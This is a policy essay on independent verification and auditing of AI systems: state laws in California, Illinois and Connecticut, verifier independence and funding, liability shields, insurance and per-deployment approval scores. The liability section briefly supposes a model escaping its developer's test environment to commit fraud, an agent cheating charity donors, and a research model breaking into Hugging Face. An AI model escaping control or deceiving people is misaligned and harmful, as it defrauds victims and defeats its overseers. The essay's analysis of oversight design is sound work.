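The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier, but no federal agency licenses verifiers yet. California and Illinois have already passed laws on outside checks, though each law provides only about half of what a working system needs. California will approve verifiers, but companies won't have to use them. Illinois will require companies to hire auditors without any body having approved those auditors.

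Such a verifier is usually called an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, independent, expert-led body that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria. IVOs resemble the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2020.

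### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, but in 2025 legislators replaced that text with a plan for certifying AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions that followed.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What the verifiers would do | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | The attorney general | Certify models and applications | A certificate is a defence to liability |
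| Later in 2025 | The attorney general | Certify models and applications | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Certify models and applications | None |
| Summer 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Check whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

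Suppose a certified model left an allergy out of a discharge summary, and the harmed patient sued the developer. Under the first version of the bill, the developer could have used the certificate as an "affirmative defense", which the law firm Pillsbury called powerful. Under the second version, the patient could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless. Under the law as signed, a court can consider an audit along with everything else.

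Dropping the shield did not satisfy the bill's critics. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California as opponents that January. TechNet, a trade group, complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because without the shield a company had much less reason to pay for a certificate.

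The next dispute was over the commission, which would have had seven members and written two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for best practice. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators then removed the commission and its standards from the bill.

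The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for reasons including poor cybersecurity and misleading audit reports.

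The law states that nobody has to hire an IVO before developing, deploying or operating an AI system. It also no longer gives IVOs the job of certifying models. California will vouch for the verifier's competence, but the agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency can reject poor ones, but the law doesn't require two IVOs to use the same test or pass mark. One might approve a discharge-summary tool that misses an allergy in one summary out of 500, while another might allow no more than one in 5,000. A vendor that knew this would probably hire the more lenient IVO.

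A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, who must register by 2029. CIO Dive reports that it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Legislators had earlier removed audit requirements from at least three California bills, including S.B. 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a possible reason, citing a letter from industry groups that argued AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. California now has rules for AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them.

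Other states have been more cautious. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the attorney general license verifiers that volunteer, and revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Kalkar and colleagues report that people surveyed for that study found IVOs useful mainly where harm is "severe or hard to reverse" or existing oversight is too weak. Connecticut is going further with a pilot of up to five IVOs.

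### What Illinois requires

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that SB 315 mostly follows California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but that only the Illinois law requires an independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for such audits, supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, each must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, public reports and honest statements.

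The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But no office checks this in advance or keeps a list of acceptable auditors. A developer could choose an IVO that California has designated, though perhaps not for the first audits, because the Illinois duty begins on the day California's rules are due.

| | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 |
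|---|---|---|
| Who approves the verifier | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Who must hire one | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| What the verifier examines | The risks of an AI system or model | Whether the developer followed the Act and its own framework |
| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company |
| Can a bad result stop a release? | No | No |

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company does what it has promised. For example, a developer might commit in its framework to finishing a set of biological weapons tests before every launch, then launch a model in March with a third of the tests still running. If the auditor discovers this in December, the model will have been on sale for nine months. The auditor would report a material deviation, with an explanation and perhaps recommendations, and the state attorney general could then sue for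 up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company that the audit covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

If the framework promised only "appropriate" testing before launch, the auditor would have much less to report, even if the company had behaved the same way. The Act requires a framework to describe how the company sets thresholds and reviews safeguards before deployment, but the company chooses the thresholds. This kind of audit is therefore most useful when the company's framework is strict.

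The audit should still catch some important failures. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The framework must also cover internal use of models, so the auditor could examine models that no customer has seen.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can remove trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives officials no express right to the unredacted report. This omission is strange because the auditor's most serious findings may well be those the company can lawfully redact.

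### A verification from plan to publication

Neither state's law describes in much detail how a verifier should work. Kalkar and colleagues describe a detailed procedure, which could apply to the hospital's discharge-summary tool.

The first question is whether a particular use of a model needs an outside check. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs one. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to set the criteria for deciding, such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. That would also stop verifiers from creating demand for their own services by declaring every use dangerous.

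The verifier then writes a plan that specifies the exact version of the system, its intended use, the people it affects, the test methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. For the hospital, the verifier might plan to have the system summarize 3,000 old patient records, have two doctors check each summary, and pass the system only if no summary omits an allergy. The verifier records the plan before testing begins and has to justify any later change.

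Fixing the plan in advance matters because a tester who runs enough comparisons will eventually find an apparent problem by chance. Suppose the tool works equally well for everyone, and the verifier compares 20 groups of patients using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A friendly verifier could also keep testing until the tool looked good. Kalkar and colleagues allow unplanned tests, which can uncover real problems, but want the report to list them separately.

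The verifier may need information from both the hospital and the developer. The hospital has the logs, the complaints and the records of what doctors did with each summary. The developer knows how it trained the model, which safeguards it added and how the model did in earlier tests. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to oblige developers to share information with verifiers of products built on their models. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about the agency's own system. When the state auditor asked for the data, the agency could not supply it completely or on time.

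A company that objects to a request would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the verifier read a document on the company's premises. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If evidence was still missing after that, the verifier could return a finding of insufficient evidence. That option is one of the best ideas in the proposal, because without it a company could improve its result by withholding evidence that would have made it fail.

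The finding would apply only to one version of the tool, used for discharge summaries in the setting tested. It would not cover dosing advice or a hospital with a different records system, and a new version of the model would need a fresh review. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories, so a three-month verification could describe a model the vendor had already replaced.

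The company could then fix the faults or dispute them. After a fix, the verifier would test again and check that the repair had not broken anything else. A panel of other IVOs would consider technical disputes, and any left unresolved would stay visible in the record.

Kalkar and colleagues would publish the results in layers:

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The assessed company and the body that oversees IVOs | The full report |
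| A regulator or court, where the company must correct something | The full report, under security rules |
| A developer or deployer whose system forms part of the product | The findings about its own part |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many assessments |
| The public | A short statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits |

They describe the findings as "evidence, not verdicts", so a regulator, buyer or insurer would still have to decide how a bad result should affect release. Patients would see only the short statement, but it would give them much more information than a badge on the vendor's website.

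Besides the verifiers, the procedure would need an oversight body, an arbitration authority, a fund administrator, certifiers of individual evaluators and institutions that validate test methods. Many of these bodies don't exist yet, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest phasing in the requirements as they are set up. All four authors work for organisations in this field, or did when they wrote, so they may overestimate how much verification is needed. A small vendor could reasonably ask for a simpler version.

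### What a frontier auditor has to see

Auditing a whole laboratory requires much deeper access than checking a hospital tool. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors may need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training process, and the company's records of its safety decisions and of how it allocates computing power. How much access they get should depend on the question they are trying to answer and how confident they need to be in the answer.

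A safe model can belong to an unsafe company, so auditors have reason to look beyond the model. An auditor who tested only the public version might find nothing wrong even if staff were using a more dangerous version without safeguards, or had left its parameters where a thief could copy them. Computing records could help reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed. Staff interviews could show that managers had overruled the safety team.

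Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Covering social effects would go well beyond the Illinois Act, which covers only catastrophic risks and uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends that audits of any frontier AI reach at least the first of its four assurance levels, and that the most advanced developers aim for the second soon. At the second level, the auditor gets more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. If a developer says that no employee can download its most capable model, a first-level auditor might rely largely on the written policy and an interview with the head of security. A second-level auditor could also examine access logs and ask engineers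 whether people work around the policy.

The Illinois Act does not specify an assurance level. It entitles the auditor to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, and Brundage and colleagues propose similar ones, but an auditor who cannot take proper notes will struggle to defend a critical finding six months later. Both a thorough audit and a superficial one could yield a report containing everything the Act lists, so readers will need to read the methods section closely.

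Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. An annual report has neither feature. A company that releases a model every two months would launch about six between annual audits.

### Who chooses and pays

In both states, the company chooses and pays its verifier. Both laws forbid the crudest form of bribery, payment that depends on the result, but leave a subtler problem.

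Suppose an audit firm has four clients that each pay it $3 million a year. Even if no client offers a bonus for a clean report, the firm loses a quarter of its income if a harsh report persuades one of them to go elsewhere. Its partners don't have to be corrupt for this to influence them. They may give the client the benefit of the doubt on close questions, which are very common in frontier AI.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Kalkar and colleagues point out that those agencies had a government designation, so a licence like California's is not enough to prevent the same problem with AI verifiers.

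A verifier's reputation gives it some reason to be strict, since buyers and insurers will eventually ignore one that approves everything. But reputations change slowly. Rating agencies also had valuable reputations, and investors learned how unreliable some of the ratings were only after a financial crisis. For catastrophic AI risks, lenient audits might continue for several years without a visible failure.

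Few people are qualified to do this work, which makes the problem worse. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. Many of them share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Critics have made the same complaint about METR's work at Anthropic. Even an honest evaluator can miss a problem that nobody in the group thinks about.

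People who have built frontier models are often the best at finding what is wrong with them. A strict ban on past ties would exclude many of these experts, while a lax one would let an engineer audit a former team. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, and Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators if they or their immediate family own shares in the assessed company. These rules deal with money and recent employment fairly well, but friendship and shared beliefs are much harder to regulate.

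Another risk is that an auditor also sells advice to the companies it audits. A firm that earns $1 million from an audit and $10 million from helping the same client improve its safety systems would be reluctant to find that those systems don't work. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for IVOs. The Illinois Act forbids an auditor and developer to have a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term, which surely covers owning shares but might not cover a consulting contract.

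Regulators could also test the verifiers. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip mock cases into an analyst's ordinary work to see whether the analyst gets them right. An oversight body could do this with a hospital tool by planting a fault that appears in 3% of its summaries. A verifier who checked 100 summaries properly would have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. One who repeatedly missed such faults would therefore be careless or too lenient. This would be very hard to do at the frontier, which has so few developers that any verifier would recognise a fake one.

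### A common fund and assigned verifiers

The most ambitious remedy would stop companies from choosing their verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay into a common fund, with fees based on the number and complexity of their systems. An independent administrator would use the money to hire a qualified IVO for each assessment. The company could object that the IVO had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

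IVOs would compete by submitting test plans. The administrator would reject any that were technically weak or insecure before comparing prices, so a cheap but superficial plan should not win. The administrator would pay for each completed stage whatever the result, and would not pay more for finding more faults. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

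In its June framework, Anthropic also suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues call more generally for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The precedents are weaker than they first appear. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products, but the FDA is a government agency with its own reviewers. American companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company hires its own auditor. Meta paid an initial $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about online content. The trust protects individual board members from Meta's displeasure, but the board relies on Meta to keep adding money.

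The closest match is probably Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer and bill the firm. The firm therefore pays for the review without choosing the reviewer, and no separate fund is needed. But the reviews are ordered case by case, so they don't provide a steady income for a young profession that needs to train people.

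A fund would have its own problems in frontier AI, where a few companies would supply most of the money. If five companies paid equal shares and one stopped training frontier models, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. The five would also share a strong interest in lobbying for lower fees. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want companies to pay in advance, those that don't to face legal action, and a public body to approve the budget.

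The administrator would become the obvious target for capture because it assigns all the verifiers. A company that can't influence its own verifier might try to influence the administrator, and so might a government that wanted to punish or protect a particular laboratory. The proposal includes fixed terms for the committee that assigns the work, rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly public audit of the fund. These protections are reasonable, but the body that designates IVOs would also house the administrator, and so would hold a lot of power even if the two were managed separately.

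Assignment also achieves little if few verifiers qualify. If there were only three capable IVOs and two had recently worked for the developer, the administrator would have no real choice. Rotation would reduce close ties between verifiers and developers, but it would also lose knowledge of a laboratory's systems, which a new team might need weeks to understand. Companies would also reasonably worry about security, since each rotation would expose their secrets to another group of outsiders. The fund could ease the shortage over time, because part of it would pay for training and for new verifiers to enter the field.

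A cheaper measure would be to let companies keep choosing their verifiers but have an oversight body recheck a random sample of the assessments. If it rechecked one in ten, a verifier that had been too lenient in five assessments would have about a 41% chance of having at least one of those five rechecked. That might be enough to worry a firm whose licence depended on the outcome, but auditors in Illinois hold no such licence.

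Either state would need a new law to create a compulsory fund. SB 813 expressly allows an IVO to take payment from the company it assesses, and SB 315 requires the developer to retain its own auditor. Illinois could get much of the benefit from a smaller amendment that let its attorney general choose each developer's auditor from California's list and charge the developer for the audit, once the list has enough names to choose from.

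## Liability protection and insurance tied to a certificate

A California bill originally gave certified AI developers a defence in court, but legislators later removed it. The strength of such a defence depends on how the law treats the certificate. A full safe harbour blocks certain lawsuits against a certified developer. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff shows otherwise. The weakest rule lets the court weigh the certificate along with other evidence.

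### A fraud victim sues the developer

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to impersonate a bank. The model writes the messages and replies that persuade a retired teacher to transfer $200,000. The police never find the criminal. Researchers had published a way around the model's fraud safeguards two months before the fraud, and the developer had not fixed the weakness, so the teacher sues the developer for negligence.

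Dean Ball proposed a full safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered and audit them annually. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims (private claims for wrongful injury or loss) over other people's misuse of their models. The teacher would therefore lose unless there was proof that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Taking two months to fix a known fault may be careless, but it probably isn't reckless unless the developer knew that criminals were using the method and did nothing.

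Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity. People cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company, and nobody holds a power company responsible for crimes committed with its electricity. Almost any human action involves intelligence, so a court could call nearly any misuse of AI foreseeable. Victims would also have reason to sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model. Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue for anyone the agent harmed, even if Anthropic had played only a small part in the harm.

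The worry about rich defendants is fair, but the telephone comparison is weaker because a phone company only carries a fraudster's words, while in the teacher's case the model wrote them. Leading developers also use classifiers to block some requests, so it is reasonable to ask whether they did this carefully.

Ball's shield has an exception for loss of control. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment and defrauded the teacher on its own, the teacher could still sue. The shield also would not have protected OpenAI from liability for the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing it. The case is harder if a customer asks an agent to raise money for a charity and the agent starts cheating donors. The customer had an honest purpose, so the shield shouldn't apply, but the developer would probably argue that careless instructions count as misuse.

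Ball also considers replacing the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption, which California's SB 813 contained for part of 2025. The presumption would change less than it seems to, because the victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. It would matter more if overturning it required unusually strong evidence, or if judges used it to dismiss cases before victims had seen the developer's internal records. In the teacher's case, those records would show when the developer learned of the fault and why it waited.

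The cost of a lawsuit could still stop the teacher from suing. A 50% chance of winning $200,000 gives an expected award of $100,000, so a case that costs $150,000 in experts and lawyers isn't worth bringing. A thousand victims of the same scheme could share those costs if they found each other.

Connecticut chose the weakest rule, which lets courts admit a certificate as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only if the state approved the verifier to check for the harm at issue. The rule comes from HB 5222, enacted as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which sets up the state's IVO pilot from October 2027 to March 2031.

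The Act doesn't say whether money lost to a fraudster counts as property damage. The jury in the teacher's case would hear about the certificate only if a judge decided that it does and the certificate covered fraud. A certificate for dangerous medical advice wouldn't qualify. Even if the certificate were admitted, the jury would consider it along with the evidence of the two-month delay, and the teacher could still win.

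A developer loses the benefit of the rule if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. A bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) interprets this to mean that the certificate would then be inadmissible. A judge might therefore have to decide whether the developer was reckless before the jury could use the certificate to decide whether it was careful.

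The rules also differ in how they treat other kinds of harm:

| Case | Ball's full safe harbour | Connecticut's Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during the developer's own tests and damages a stranger's property | No protection | The certificate is evidence, if it covers that risk |
| A hospital's discharge summary omits an allergy and a patient is hurt | No protection, because nobody misused the model | The certificate is evidence, if it covers that risk |
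| The state attorney general sues under a consumer protection law | No protection | The court cannot admit the certificate |

*Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, by the Connecticut business lobby CBIA, objects that the pilot provides no true safe harbour and could lead to compulsory verification. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, calls the evidence rule a "meaningful market incentive". Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. CBIA has the better argument about the size of the incentive, because a developer could often try to show a jury an independent audit without any special law, and the Act keeps the certificate out of every case brought by a state agency.

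Connecticut may not learn much about the rule's effect before it has to decide what to do next. The consumer protection department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then, the department can count how many companies joined, but few lawsuits over verified models will have reached a verdict.

### When a developer cannot pay for the harm

Removing liability would matter less if liability did little to make developers careful, which may be true for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer cannot pay more than it has, so it expects to pay only 1% of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $0.9 billion of expected harm.

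A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm. If the law made the developer pay for accidents regardless of fault, the safeguard would save the developer only $50 million in expected damages. A developer that cared only about money would not pay $80 million for the safeguard.

Negligence law works somewhat better here, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts consider the safeguard part of reasonable care, buying it saves the developer its entire expected liability of $100 million. The developer would then buy the safeguard for $80 million but not for $300 million, even though society would gain a net $200 million at the higher price.

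*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it causes, how likely it is to escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers usually know more than officials about their models, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation.

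Victims of smaller harms may also be unable to sue. A fraud victim would first have to find out which model the criminal had used. If only one victim in 20 could do that, a developer whose carelessness led to $40 million of fraud would face claims for about $2 million.

Regulation can also fail, because officials who don't understand a risk may require the wrong precautions. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, therefore finds that society generally does best by using both. This result counts against a full safe harbour, which largely replaces liability for misuse with inspection. Letting courts weigh a certificate instead would keep both liability and inspection.

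The argument also raises doubts about one of Ball's compromises, which would shield developers from misuse claims below a threshold such as $500 million and weaken or remove the shield above it. A $10 billion company can pay for any harm below the threshold, so the shield would remove liability where it could deter harm fairly well, provided victims can trace the harm. Above the threshold, liability could still help deter harms of a few billion dollars, but it would do much less to prevent a $100 billion disaster because the company couldn't pay for most of the damage. The problem is smaller for a company as large as Google, which could pay far more.

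### Careful before the audit, careless afterwards

A developer with a full liability shield has less reason to stay careful once it is certified. Suppose that in March someone publishes a new way around its fraud safeguards. A repair would cost $2 million and prevent $8 million of losses to victims. A developer that expected to pay half of those losses would make the repair immediately. With a shield, it could save money by waiting until the next audit in December, unless it feared for its reputation or its certificate.

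Ball relies partly on a severe penalty to keep the private bodies strict. If the commission revoked a lax body's licence, every developer the body had certified would lose its liability protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore want to avoid a body known for leniency. But the threat becomes less credible as a body gains clients. If a body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and the commission might well hesitate.

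The best reply to the worry that a liability shield would make developers careless is that few would agree to an audit without one. An audit can weaken a developer's position in court. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs a record of them. If a verifier had warned the developer about the fault in its fraud safeguards, that warning could be the teacher's best evidence. A competitor that had never hired a verifier would have no such document to hand over.

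This reply is persuasive where certification is voluntary. It is much weaker in Illinois, where large frontier developers must hire auditors from 2028, so a liability shield would reward them for obeying the law. A legislature that relies on voluntary certification could offer a presumption of reasonable care that ends if the developer leaves a known fault unrepaired for a set period, such as 30 days. Connecticut's condition about required corrections is similar, although the benefit at stake is small.

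A liability shield would also leave the teacher uncompensated for the $200,000 loss. Ball argues that lawsuits are an inefficient way to compensate people, because victims receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But unlike that programme, Ball's proposal includes no fund to pay victims, in this case those harmed by AI misuse. Certified developers could finance one. If each developer's contribution rose with the losses its models had helped cause, the fund would also give developers a reason to stay careful after the audit.

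### What insurers test

An insurer has a better reason than most inspectors to be strict, because it pays if it was too lenient. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla first tests how well a tool works, and a policy might pay out if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers later fell from 95% to 85%. This works best when somebody can count the errors, such as allergies missing from a patient's record.

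The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also launched in 2025, combines certification with insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents that businesses sell or use, and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside testers try to make the agent give harmful answers, invent facts or misuse the tools it controls, and they repeat the tests at least every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance for them on the basis of this certification.

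AIUC earns money from the idea that certified agents are safer, so its word isn't enough evidence for it. A fair test would compare several years of insurance claims involving certified agents with those involving similar uncertified ones, but the policies are too new for that. A firm that designs the standard and arranges the policies also has less reason to be strict if other insurers cover the losses.

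Data on losses are generally poor. The United States has no standardised, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, and the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace one. To set a price, an insurer also needs to know how many similar systems ran for a year without trouble, which a list of incidents doesn't include.

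Suppose an insurer has covered 100 similar agents for a year without a claim. By the rule of three, the yearly claim rate could still be as high as 3%. For a policy that would pay $10 million, the expected cost could be anything from almost nothing to $300,000 a year. If the agents run on the same underlying model, one new attack could also lead to claims from all 100 customers in the same week. Car insurers rarely face this problem because their customers' crashes are mostly independent of one another.

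Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

These exclusions can unintentionally create a gate. If the hospital's own policy stopped covering errors by generative AI, the hospital might refuse to buy the discharge-summary tool unless the vendor had separate insurance. A vendor that failed the insurer's tests would lose the sale, though it could still sell the tool to a hospital that didn't require that insurance.

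### Could compulsory insurance stop a release?

If the law banned the release of a model without insurance, insurers could block a release by refusing to cover the model. But they might refuse for reasons unrelated to its safety. Ball describes how vaccine makers, aeroplane makers and day-care providers struggled to get affordable cover in the 1980s because the liability system had become so unpredictable. If the same thing happened to AI, an insurance requirement would block safe and dangerous models alike.

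Setting the amount of cover would also be difficult. A $500 million requirement would help ensure that successful claims by the teacher and other victims of ordinary fraud were paid. But it would add little pressure on the $10 billion developer to prevent a $100 billion disaster, since it already has much more than $500 million to lose. If the law required the full $100 billion, probably no group of insurers would provide it, and the requirement would block even a model whose benefits were many times its $1 billion of expected harm.

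American nuclear law combines insurance with a shared pool. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers each promised $5 billion, the pool would cover only a quarter of a $100 billion loss, but it would still give each developer a strong reason, which they now lack, to care about the others' safety.

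Compulsory insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as fraud and errors in hospital records, because insurers could learn from those losses and adjust their prices within a few years. If an insurer refused to cover a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, the refusal would show little except that the insurer couldn't estimate the risk.

### Would buyers reward a certificate?

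If customers wanted it, a certificate might pay for itself even without liability protection or insurance benefits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that customers currently have no reliable way to tell a trustworthy system from one that is merely well advertised. Economists call this a market for lemons, after a paper about used cars.

Suppose half of discharge-summary tools are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $60,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay about $80,000 for either. If a good tool costs $90,000 a year to provide, its vendor loses money and eventually leaves the market. If the vendor had a certificate that hospitals trusted, it could charge up to $100,000, so the certificate would be worth getting if it cost less than $10,000 per customer a year.

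Few existing schemes give buyers that kind of signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten of them, including the EU's AI Act and several voluntary standards, and rated only the Swiss Digital Trust Label as strong in this respect. Six gave buyers no signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also want the higher levels of a certificate to require evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, which none of the ten schemes required. For the hospital, this could mean showing that the summaries save doctors time or reduce errors after discharge.

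The paper's most encouraging precedent is SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data. Large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers, which made it nearly compulsory without a law. AI certificates could spread the same way.

There is little evidence that buyers would pay more for certified products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% of whom agreed that companies with more responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. These are investors' opinions and don't show that any buyer paid more for certification. Papakonstantinou and colleagues have no data of their own on buyers, and they concede that many choose on price, convenience, speed or brand. For that reason, they recommend building certificates into purchasing rules and insurance prices.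 Demand would then partly have to come from institutions that require certificates.

Even strong demand from buyers would do little to protect the teacher from the fraud, because the developer's customer was the criminal, who would have preferred a model with weaker safeguards. Hospitals, by contrast, will pay for a model that misses fewer allergies because they and their patients suffer from its mistakes.

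## Approving a use instead of a model

A model that rarely leaves an allergy out of a discharge summary may still be dangerous when it advises on doses. Several researchers therefore want to require separate approval for each deployment, meaning one model doing one job in one product. The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk uses already works partly like this, and Kalkar and colleagues would limit a private verifier's findings to one version of a tool in one setting.

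Models' abilities vary a lot between similar tasks. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex problem, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it. An approval for "consulting" would have covered both kinds of task.

### The AI Deployment Authorisation Score

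*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes the most formal version of the idea. An assessor describes the deployment, including the model, its data, its intended use, the actions it can take, who supervises it and how it can be stopped. The assessor then scores the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions. Risk covers the probability and severity of harm. Alignment is how well the system's behaviour fits its users' goals, professional norms and the law. Externality covers effects on other people, such as discrimination. Control is how reliably people can override the system or shut it down, and Auditability is how complete its logs and records are.

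Each country would set thresholds for each field, and a high-risk system would have to reach all five. If *s* is the score on a dimension and *τ* its threshold, the rule is

approve only if *s* ≥ *τ* on every dimension

Each score must exceed the threshold, so a system can't make up for missing logs with high accuracy. For safety-critical systems, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold.

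Saparning defines Risk as expected harm but requires a high score, so a more harmful system would pass more easily. Externality has the same mistake. The example below reverses both scales so that 100 is always best. It scores one hospital system for two uses, with invented numbers.

| Dimension | Threshold | Drafting discharge summaries | Advising on doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 80 | 90 (86–94) | 70 (61–79) |
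| Alignment | 80 | 88 (84–92) | 86 (82–90) |
| Externality | 70 | 82 (75–89) | 81 (74–88) |
| Control | 85 | 93 (90–96) | 90 (86–94) |
| Auditability | 80 | 84 (78–90) | 84 (78–90) |

The summary-drafting use fails only on Auditability. Its estimate of 84 is high enough, but the lower end of the interval, 78, is not. Perhaps two wards don't save the model's first draft, so nobody can check later what the doctor changed. The hospital could fix that and apply again. Dosing advice would still fail after that fix because of its Risk score. A rule that required an average score of 80 would have approved both uses, since they average 87 and 82.

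An approved system would get a digitally signed certificate that names the permitted use and expires on a set date. The issuer could revoke it after a serious accident or if the system changed too much. A system could also be approved with conditions, such as extra logging, but the formal rule has only approval and denial, so it isn't clear which systems that fall just short of approval would qualify.

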